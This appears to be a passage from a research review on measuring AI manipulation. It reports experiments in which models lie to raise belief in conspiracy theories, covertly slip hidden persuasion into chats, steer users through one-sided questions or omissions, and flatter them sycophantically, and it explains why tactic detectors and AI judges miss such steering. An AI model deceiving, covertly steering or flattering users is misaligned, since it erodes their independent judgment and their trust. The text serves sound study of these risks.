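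In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's promoting conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Assistant C similarly gives accurate figures but leaves out the shop takings, though its designers believe their conclusion. Checking an assistant's claims one by one would not catch either practice.

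The fourth experiment compared newer models, again with permission to lie. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points when it was told to promote the theory. Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most, though 41% of its claims were false, compared with over 80% for the others. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model clearly doesn't have to lie more to persuade more.

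After the conversations, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, then used an AI to rebut its false claims. Among those who had talked to the model without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This suggests that the damage is reversible, at least when someone knows which claims were false and says so immediately. It is unclear, however, whether people recognised the better evidence or went along with whichever AI they heard last. In a single session, one participant who had talked to the standard model went from 49% confidence that the government spreads chemicals from planes to control behaviour, to 99%, and then to 10%.

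People were more careful about what they would repeat in public. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking and rose by about 9 points after Claude or Grok promoted it, though the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. A letter to the council is also a public statement, so an assistant might change Lena's private opinion without changing what she is willing to sign.

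### More claims than anyone can check

If false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, something other than accuracy must make AI persuasive. Researchers have good evidence that the number of claims is a large part of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 conversations and found that instructions that led the AI to make more checkable claims also made it more persuasive.

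Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, and the other person rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The shifts below are relative to a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
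| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. People could give away part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more to Save the Children than those who'd had an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence.

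Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment can't prove that making fewer claims eliminated the AI's lead. But persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

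The limit also added friction, since people had to wait a minute and a half for each short message. The slower AI shifted their views 4.2 points less. This might have protected them or deprived them of useful information, depending on whether the claims were true. People judged the claims' accuracy poorly, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had made things up. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones.

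If all 37 claims are true but nobody has time to inspect them, is this still rational persuasion? Half the conversations lasted less than 14 minutes. A 14-minute conversation leaves about 23 seconds per claim, including reading and typing. Lena could look up the daily fee in that time, but she couldn't evaluate a study of shop takings.

One defence is that we accept unchecked claims all the time. A doctor who knows far more than the patient isn't manipulating anyone by explaining a diagnosis, and the patient can check it later. Lena can likewise keep the transcript and look things up tomorrow. The volume may even help her, because an assistant that tells her more is more likely to include the fact that matters to her.

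Whether that defence works depends partly on why making more claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little weight, that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a person is most receptive to, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, Lena would be responding to the content of the claims. In the third, she would be responding to the length of the list, and 37 trivial facts might persuade her just as much. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

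The defence also assumes that the assistant chose its claims fairly. Lena could check every item on a list of 37 benefits and still not learn about a single drawback. In practice, she is trusting the assistant to tell the truth and to leave out nothing important. That trust can be reasonable, but it means she is changing her mind because she trusts the assistant, even though the conversation looks like an argument she has judged for herself.

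Giving someone a large number of true claims is rational persuasion only if they have a real chance to examine the case, including what might be missing from it. An assistant could give them that chance by presenting the few strongest points on each side, with sources, and letting them ask for more. If its maker preferred the larger number of claims because it changed more minds, the practice would be manipulative on Klenk's account, even though every claim was true.

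A fast stream of claims may also leave people less opportunity to argue back. Tomaino has found that people argue back less against an AI and are persuaded more. That might be because of what they believe about AI or how an AI converses. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which debunking worked whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. This suggests that debunking doesn't depend on people believing they're talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to an AI or a human, and suspect that the AI's long, rapid messages made it harder to think of objections.

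After five to ten months, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither kept much of its effect, but the AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did. Opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to be less stable, so if the AI had persuaded people simply because they failed to think, we would expect its effect to have faded faster.

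### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all of these people took part in a persuasive conversation because researchers paid them to. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part in ordinary life is getting someone's attention. A company that wanted to influence its users could try to avoid this problem by slipping arguments into conversations about other things.

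Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test this. It had web search, voice and a phone app, like commercial assistants, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random:

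- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences for or against basic income as "a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. Users with a view on basic income got arguments against that view. The few neutral users got arguments for a side chosen at random.

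| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift toward the AI's side, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences that named basic income | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |
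| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is small and might be close to zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.069, and the one-point change in support for the payment wasn't significant. Seven weekly surveys during the study detected no effect.

This is partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had come across the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

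Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden instruction moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the chatbot's argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark may just be a weak argument. Both models were able to persuade, since they had produced large shifts on basic income when the researchers tested them in open conversations before the launch.

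The secrecy also only partly worked. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the covert group found theirs a little more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But their trust in it and how much they used it didn't change, so a company that tracked only those two measures would have missed the negative reactions.

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to make a chatbot persuade people effectively without their noticing by changing its instructions alone. The evidence supports this well for remarks that a chatbot inserts into conversations about something else. But in an earlier test on the same service, hidden instructions shifted opinions when the conversation was about the topic itself. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social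 media more positively or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

That is five times the effect of the covert remarks, though on a different topic and with different survey questions. It is also closer to Lena's situation, because she brings up the charge herself when she asks for help with a letter about it, so the assistant doesn't need to find an opening.

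The tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion may also narrow with time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when some of the covert remarks were already weeks old. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. We therefore don't know how long either effect lasted. If the open effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different issues and countries, and the covert effect would presumably fade too.

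### What this leaves untested about covert friction

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to make a case, so the experiment didn't test friction, such as asking awkward questions, making users wait or withholding help until they had considered an objection. Some results would still carry over to Assistant B, which questions only opponents of the charge, but others probably wouldn't.

B would reach a limited number of people, since few ever ask an assistant about a congestion charge. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of its American users' conversations. But B would reach every opponent who asked it for a letter, and those are the people whose opinions the council will count.

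B may also be harder to notice. A remark about basic income can seem out of place in a conversation about household budgets, but a question about Lena's letter looks like ordinary help with the letter. If users detected the covert chatbot because its remarks didn't quite fit, they would be less likely to detect B. No experiment described here has tested this.

We also don't know whether a hidden question would move people more or less than a hidden assertion. Research on self-persuasion gives some reason to think a question would move them more. Hackenburg and colleagues provide a little evidence against this. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But this comparison groups several methods together,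 and the persuaders chose their own methods.

Unlike B, the experiment also pushed people in both directions. Its chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so if a company did the same to a whole population, many of the shifts would cancel out. A company that wanted more support for basic income would argue only with opponents. In a later, unplanned analysis, the covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations on opponents and 0.022 on supporters, partly because the chatbot could work in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it.

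Finally, Velez and colleagues measured opinions, while B can change the number of letters the council receives without changing many opinions.

### When nobody chose a side

An assistant can also shift opinions in one direction without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (October 2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had 616 people in Britain rate feminism on a scale from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a comparison group recorded a short statement of their views.

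A chatbot instructed to maintain that feminism hadn't gone far enough moved its users 0.96 points toward that view relative to the comparison group. Another that maintained the opposite moved its users 0.38 points the other way. Neither was instructed to persuade. A third chatbot with no assigned position still moved its users 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

Frantzi and colleagues think training gave the model a leaning, which would also explain why it argued better for one side. When it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, it offered evidence in 98% of conversations and usually engaged with people's reasons, even if they disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it engaged with the reasons of only a quarter of those who disagreed, changed the subject more often, and asked more leading questions.

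These leading questions were associated with a smaller shift, but this doesn't show that leading questions are ineffective, because the model may have used them when it had little else to offer. The study also used one model, since retired, and one topic, on which good arguments may be easier to find for one side. Social pressure could have affected the answers too.

The shift in the group whose chatbot had no assigned position is therefore hard to interpret. If the model leaned one way and chose its points accordingly, it was pushing people in a direction nobody had planned, as B would be if its pattern were an accident of training. But people who spend ten minutes discussing a question may also notice considerations they had missed, and these may favour one side. We can't use the comparison group to tell these explanations apart, because recording a short statement involves much less thought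 than a ten-minute conversation. Li and colleagues detected no such slant with their neutral questioner, so a chatbot without instructions to persuade doesn't always produce one.

People's impressions of the conversation were a poor guide to its influence. The researchers coded GPT-4o as sycophantic in at least 87% of conversations in every group. People found it more persuasive when it was sycophantic, but sycophancy wasn't associated with how far their opinions moved.

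### What the size of a shift leaves out

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction had a tenth of the effect of an open argument, even though most people would object to its secrecy. A limit on how far an assistant may shift opinion would therefore have stopped the open conversation and allowed the covert one. Regulators could use such a limit against manipulation only if manipulation moved people further than honest argument.

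When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward its side, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Perhaps only good evidence can persuade many people to abandon a belief completely. But we can't infer much about any one person from this difference between groups. The participant who became 99% sure about the chemicals from planes, for example, had moved 50 points on the basis of invented evidence.

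A small average shift can be misleading too. If an assistant pushes Lena two points toward the charge and her neighbour two points away from it, the average shift is zero, even if the assistant deceived them both.

Even if we look only at Lena, the same two-point shift could come from traffic counts she checked or from Assistant C hiding the fall in shop takings. To tell which, we would need to know what the assistant showed her, what it left out, and whether she would have moved the other way if the evidence had pointed there.

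## How researchers now measure manipulation by AI

A belief shift alone doesn't show whether an assistant manipulated anyone, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Some label the tactics in an assistant's messages. Others measure what people believe or do afterwards, look for a hidden incentive behind the advice, or search real conversations for signs that users are letting the assistant judge for them. These methods can give different results for the same conversation, and most of them would not detect what is wrong with Assistant B.

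### Labelling the tactics

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, built a benchmark, or standard test, from 1,000 invented situations in which someone asks an AI for advice, for example about a purchase, a career or a public controversy. Each test has four steps:

1. The tested model gets a description of the user's weaknesses and a hidden goal that it must not mention.
2. It talks for four turns with a simulated user played by GPT-4o, which has instructions to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the model targets a weakness.
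3. GPT-4o then acts as judge. It reads both the conversation and the model's private reasoning, and scores 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. They include fabrication, false urgency, and "strategic sandbagging", which means posing as neutral while favouring a conclusion.
4. The scores add up to a total out of 150.

Of the 13 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranked above three of those four on a leaderboard of general ability, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

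Because the researchers gave every model a hidden goal, the scores partly measure how readily each model pursues such a goal. They don't show how a model would treat Lena without one. The judge's instructions also encourage it to find manipulation. Under them, even one extra sentence of empathy counts if the model planned it as a tactic, and they include the line "Do not give 0 lightly!" Human annotators' scores correlated moderately with the judge's (0.46), after an adjustment for how harshly each annotator scored.

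Some of the rules would also flag good teaching. Withholding concrete solutions for two turns in a row can count as "dependency", and avoiding a clear verdict for two turns can count as "obfuscation". The AI tutor Khanmigo withholds solutions on purpose. Even when it can give the area of a triangle, it acts as if the student must find it, which looks like sandbagging.

When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy first, its benchmark scores for dependency and emotional blackmail fell, but those for sandbagging, obfuscation and two other strategies rose. They suggest that the increases may reflect more cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the benchmark partly penalises models for appropriate caution.

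### Measuring what people believe and do

Simulated users can't show whether a tactic works on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its nine experiments covered public policy, investing and health supplements.

If the congestion charge had been one of the policies, Lena would have rated her support from 0 to 100, discussed it with Gemini for at least five turns, and rated it again. She could then have signed a petition and given part of her bonus to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

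- **Explicit steering:** Gemini had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Non-explicit steering:** Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to use such cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **No AI:** people turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

For people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards, the researchers counted belief flips, meaning moves across the midpoint of 50. For everyone else, they recorded whether the existing belief grew stronger. If Gemini argued for the charge, a move by Lena from 49 to 51 would count as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 would not.

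They reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 opponents flip after reading the cards and 30 of 100 flip after talking to Gemini. The odds of flipping are 20/80 = 0.25 with the cards and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 with Gemini, so the odds ratio is 0.43/0.25 ≈ 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini had the same effect as the cards.

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
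| --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures, with no significant difference in donations | No significant difference |
| Investing | Both changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs |
| Health | Explicit steering flipped more beliefs, but non-explicit steering strengthened fewer | Explicit steering flipped more beliefs |

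The cards were also one-sided, so these comparisons measure Gemini's effect beyond that of a biased leaflet, not its full effect. In the health experiments, the cards quoted invented focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain Gemini's weaker results there. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't test an assistant in one country and assume the results hold elsewhere.

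Researchers can't use an outcome measure like this to tell correction from deception unless they know the truth. Here the policies were contested and the funds and supplements didn't exist, so they had no known truth to check against. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to manipulative cues or to ordinary persuasion.

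### Looking for the hidden incentive

Another approach starts from the assistant's goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUPPET, a classification of manipulative tactics and incentives, and tested it on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. People asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations it had a harmful hidden incentive, such as promoting unnecessary spending. In others it had a prosocial one, such as pointing out cheaper options, or none. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

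The paper's first version emphasized that harmful incentives produced larger belief shifts than prosocial ones. The later version instead emphasizes that detecting manipulative tactics does little to predict how far beliefs move. The evidence on harmful incentives is now in an appendix, which reports that people in the harmful conditions were about twice as likely to shift toward the harmful belief.

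These findings are compatible, because an incentive can affect what people end up believing even if nobody can identify the tactics involved. But the appendix result is less striking than its original emphasis suggests, because a chatbot told to push people toward a belief should move more of them that way than one told to push them away from it. The result therefore doesn't show that bad aims are inherently more persuasive than good ones, and the later version presents it as a check that GPT-4o followed its instructions.

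The validation results give some reason to look for hidden incentives. Two trained annotators labelled the tactics in 98 messages and chose the same label 55% of the time, for an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was higher, at 0.80, when they rated how strongly the assistant was pursuing a hidden incentive, though they rated only 17 conversations.

Human ratings of incentive pursuit averaged 4.54 out of 5 when there was a hidden incentive and 1.42 when there wasn't. An AI judge's ratings differed much less, averaging 2.17 and 1.17. A company that used an AI judge to screen its assistants might therefore miss incentives that a careful human reader would notice.

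### Why tactics don't predict effects

Shen and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs shifted more in conversations where the assistant used more manipulative tactics. They ran detection prompts from four earlier research projects on all 1,035 conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a simple rating of how persuasive the assistant was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

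This is good evidence that detecting tactics is no substitute for measuring influence. It is weaker evidence that the tactics don't work, because the researchers compared the scores with the size of each shift and ignored its direction. Talking someone out of a bad investment counted the same as talking them into one. The analysis also included conversations without a hidden incentive, where honest advice can change people's minds.

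The Google DeepMind experiments found something similar, and they do account for the direction of belief change. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained at least one of eight manipulative cues under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement toward Gemini's side, while maligning other people or making users doubt their surroundings was associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of associations they tested, and Gemini may have used appeals to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

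CogManip seems to contradict this. Its manipulation scores correlate at −0.89 with an index of how well the simulated user resisted. But the same AI judge produced both scores, so signs of manipulation in a conversation could easily have led it to give the user a lower resistance score as well. The correlation is also between averages for each model and type of situation, and averaging usually makes relationships look stronger than they are in individual conversations.

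A more basic problem is that the index gives users higher scores for keeping their original stance. The judge looks for changes in how the user understands the issue, perceives its risks or makes the decision. A user who learns an important fact may change in all of these ways. If Lena drops an argument because an assistant shows her that the daily fee is £5, not £50, the index could record a loss of resistance.

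Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the tactic detectors managed. But the best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average amount people's beliefs moved. Without personal information about the users, two of the four models did slightly worse than that. The models can tell roughly who moved more than others, but they can't replace asking people what they believe.

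### Showing users the tactics

A detector might still help if it warned people during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such an interface, called DISARM, in a study of 488 people who sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Of these, 238 used DISARM.

After the AI's third reply, DISARM interrupted the conversation with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a tagged reply to see the suspect phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, styled like a nutrition label.

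People who used DISARM moved 3.3 points toward the AI's objective on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people who didn't use it. DISARM users also trusted the AI's intentions less and thought its advice was more biased.

DISARM, however, displayed the AI's own plan rather than detecting tactics in its replies. Before each reply, the AI planned which tactic and incentive to use, if any. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance). An AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11), so they abandoned that approach. For now, the interface works only with an assistant that reports its own tactics.

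The experiment also had no honest assistant, so we can't tell whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more suspicious. If the same notice had appeared above sound advice and also reduced its influence by 78%, DISARM would have been making people discount good reasons. The notice is itself a kind of friction, and judging it requires the same distinction between pushing beliefs in a particular direction and making them more accurate.

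Smith and colleagues also studied how people replied to the manipulative AI. They sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users, including those sent before the notice appeared, into 16 strategies, which they grouped into five categories. A message could fall into more than one.

| What the user did | Share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% |
| Argued with the content, for example by giving a counterexample | 28.4% |
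| Tried to change how the AI responded, for example by asking for the other side | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged the AI's motives | 4.6% |

People questioned the AI's claims about six times as often as they questioned why it was making them. Those who resisted less tended to move further toward the AI's objective, with a correlation of 0.28. This doesn't prove that resisting protected anyone, since people who were harder to persuade may also have argued more. The researchers coded only the conversations with warnings, so we don't know how much people would have resisted without a warning.

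Someone in Lena's position would therefore be more likely to dispute an argument about traffic than to ask whether the assistant treats supporters differently, which is the question that matters with B.

### Signs of lost agency in real use

In all these experiments, researchers gave an AI a goal and observed what happened. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, instead looked for problems in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using automated methods designed to protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with a distorted picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or have them act against their values.

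Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal subjects such as relationships. In some, Claude validated people's beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so ratings would be a poor way to find such conversations.

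This method doesn't require a hidden goal, so it can reveal problems that nobody intended. But it measures only potential harm, because a conversation rarely shows what someone later believes or does. It is also better at finding too little friction than biased friction. If Lena had an assistant write her whole letter and sent it unread, that might count as a warning sign. The conversation would probably look healthier if B first asked what would change her mind and she thought carefully before answering.

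### Honest criticism and polite steering

Suppose an assistant tells Lena, "Your fee is wrong. It's £5, not £50, and the council may dismiss a letter with a mistake like that." This assistant is correcting her. Another assistant politely asks her about bus queues, children walking to school and quieter streets, but never about who would have to pay. Its questions lead her toward supporting the charge, and it doesn't question people who support it. Nobody has tested these conversations with the instruments, but the instruments' rules suggest what result each would give.

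| What the method looks for | Blunt correction | Polite, one-sided questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics in the text | Possibly an appeal to fear, or an attempt to make her doubt herself | Probably nothing, unless the judge can read a plan to steer her |
| Change in belief or behaviour | A shift, if she softens her opposition | The same shift, if she softens by as much |
| Hidden incentive | None | One, if somebody gave the assistant a goal and left evidence of it |
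| Lost agency | Possibly a concern, if she accepts the correction without checking | Probably none, because she seems to be thinking for herself |

Labels that depend on wording carry the greatest risk of false alarms. PUPPET's list of tactics illustrates gaslighting with the question "Are you sure that's really what you want?" and includes appeals to experts under "authority". An honest assistant might ask that question before Lena sends an angry letter, or cite a researcher because the research is relevant. Whether either is manipulative depends on facts outside the wording, such as whether the assistant has grounds for doubt and whether the researcher really made the claim.

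Making the detectors less likely to flag manipulation would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't help them detect that the question of who pays was left out. None of the eight cues in the Google DeepMind evaluation covers omission. CogManip's rule on sandbagging does mention hiding alternatives, but its judge relies on private reasoning that reveals the model's preference, and there may be no such reasoning if B's pattern is an accident of training.

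Researchers could use an outcome measure for the correction, because the council publishes the fee and they could check whether Lena's belief about it became more accurate. They can't do that for her view of whether the charge is fair. Even a perfect record of her conversation with B would leave out the supporters, who got their letters without being asked anything.

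## Tests that could separate help from steering

Researchers can detect Assistant B's one-sided questioning only by comparing how it treats different people, and users are unlikely to notice it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the consistently right AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People who got no feedback followed the consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time. Lena is in a similar position to this second group, because she will never get feedback on whether the charge is fair.

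Six tests could cover more together than any one of them does alone. Some adapt published methods and others are new proposals.

| Test | What researchers compare | Origin | Accounts of manipulation it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split the shift | Belief shifts when a side is true and when it is false | New formulas, based on published measures | Failure to track reasons, trickery |
| Swap the opinion | How hard the assistant pushes supporters and opponents | Published tests of political bias | Hidden influence, cluster view |
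| Disclose the rule | The effect on people who know the rule and people who don't | Published for persuasion, new for friction | Hidden influence |
| Test later without AI | Reasoning about a new question | Published | Bypassed reason, carelessness about reasons |
| Ask for endorsement | Views before and after people see what was left out | New, based on philosophical work | Trickery, hidden influence |
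| Measure the cost of declining | Who gives up when declining is easy or hard | New, based on work on nudges and sludge | Pressure, Mistake Account |

### Splitting the shift

Suppose researchers ask people about claims with known answers, such as whether a charge in another town cut traffic by a fifth, and choose the claims so that each side is right half the time. Call one side S. Let *a* be the average shift toward S when S is true, and *b* the average shift toward S when S is false, both measured against people who met no friction. Then:

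- directional pull = (*a* + *b*)/2
- truth-tracking gain = (*a* − *b*)/2

Pull is the average movement toward S. Gain is the average movement toward the truth. When S is false, a shift of *b* toward S takes people away from the truth, so gain is the average of *a* and −*b*.

In the 70% model, where only people who said no had to look again, the share saying yes rose by 0.21 whether or not yes was true, so pull is 0.21 and gain is zero. Suppose another kind of friction raises the share saying yes from 70% to 80% when yes is true and lowers it from 30% to 20% when yes is false. Then *a* is 0.10 and *b* is −0.10, so pull is zero and gain is 0.10, which means ten more people in every hundred answer correctly.

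We can apply the formulas to published experiments by letting S be whichever side the AI argued for. The figures are points on a 100-point scale, without a comparison group subtracted.

| Experiment | Shift when the AI's side was true | Shift when it was false | Pull | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning questions, AI told to persuade | 29 | 37 | 33 | −4 |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o allowed to lie | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
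| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

The top row comes from an experiment by Jones and colleagues with 123 students. In the last of five conversations, the AI always argued against the student's first answer, so it was right about half the time. The difference between 29 and 37 wasn't significant, so the gain may be zero. The pull was large partly because the researchers picked questions on which students felt unsure.

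The other rows use results from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues and treat every conspiracy theory as false, which is roughly right. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the pull and raised the gain. But the pull was still more than twice the gain, so people's beliefs depended more on which side the AI took than on which side was true.

The closest published measure comes from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), which studies how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It compares a judge's belief in the true answer after an AI argues for it with the judge's belief in the false answer after an AI argues for that. In the paper's example, these are 0.8 and 0.6. If the judge started at 0.5, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, which gives a pull of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1. The paper uses the difference between logarithms,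 but the idea is the same.

They also explain why accuracy alone is a poor measure. A judge who believed whatever the AI said would be right most of the time without checking anything, because current models usually argue for the right answer when they can choose. Friction has the same problem, because an assistant that knows the answers and pushes everyone toward them would have a high gain even if its users had only learned to obey. The test therefore needs some questions on which the assistant is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "consultancy" experiments that already do this. A single AI adviser answers a judge's questions, and researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time.

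Psychologists use signal detection theory to make a similar distinction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI systems that review other systems' work. A reviewer may become more accurate by getting better at telling flawed work from sound work, or just by flagging more work as flawed. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), most measures meant to protect language models from misinformation had more effect on how readily the models accepted claims in general than on how well they told true claims from false ones.

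The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In the 70% model, the one-sided second look raises the standard signal-detection measure of sensitivity from about 1.05 to 1.32 without increasing the number of people who answer correctly. This happens because people who have read two reports know more, but the assistant's rule uses the extra knowledge for one side only. Researchers should choose their measure before they see the results.

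Pull isn't always a fault. Suppose a slanted leaflet has made people too doubtful, so that 50% say yes when yes is true and 10% say yes when it is false. Friction that raises these figures to 70% and 30% has a pull of 0.20 and no gain, but it only undoes the leaflet's slant. Researchers should therefore report where people started as well as how far they moved.

The split also doesn't measure how an assistant persuades people. Assistant C, which hides the fall in shop takings, could score well if its designers are right about the charge. A developer who knows the test consists of factual questions could make an assistant even-handed on those and one-sided about fairness. Testers could make this harder by putting the claims inside ordinary requests for letters.

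### Swapping the user's opinion

In this test, researchers send the assistant the same request twice, once from a supporter and once from an opponent of the same position, and compare how often and how strongly it challenges each. B would fail this test. It needs no human participants, so a company could run it before every release.

Anthropic uses a "Paired Prompts" method to check whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores such pairs for even-handedness, refusals and hedging, and calculates how much more the model hedges or refuses on one side. It found that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, so a model that passes in English may fail in Spanish.

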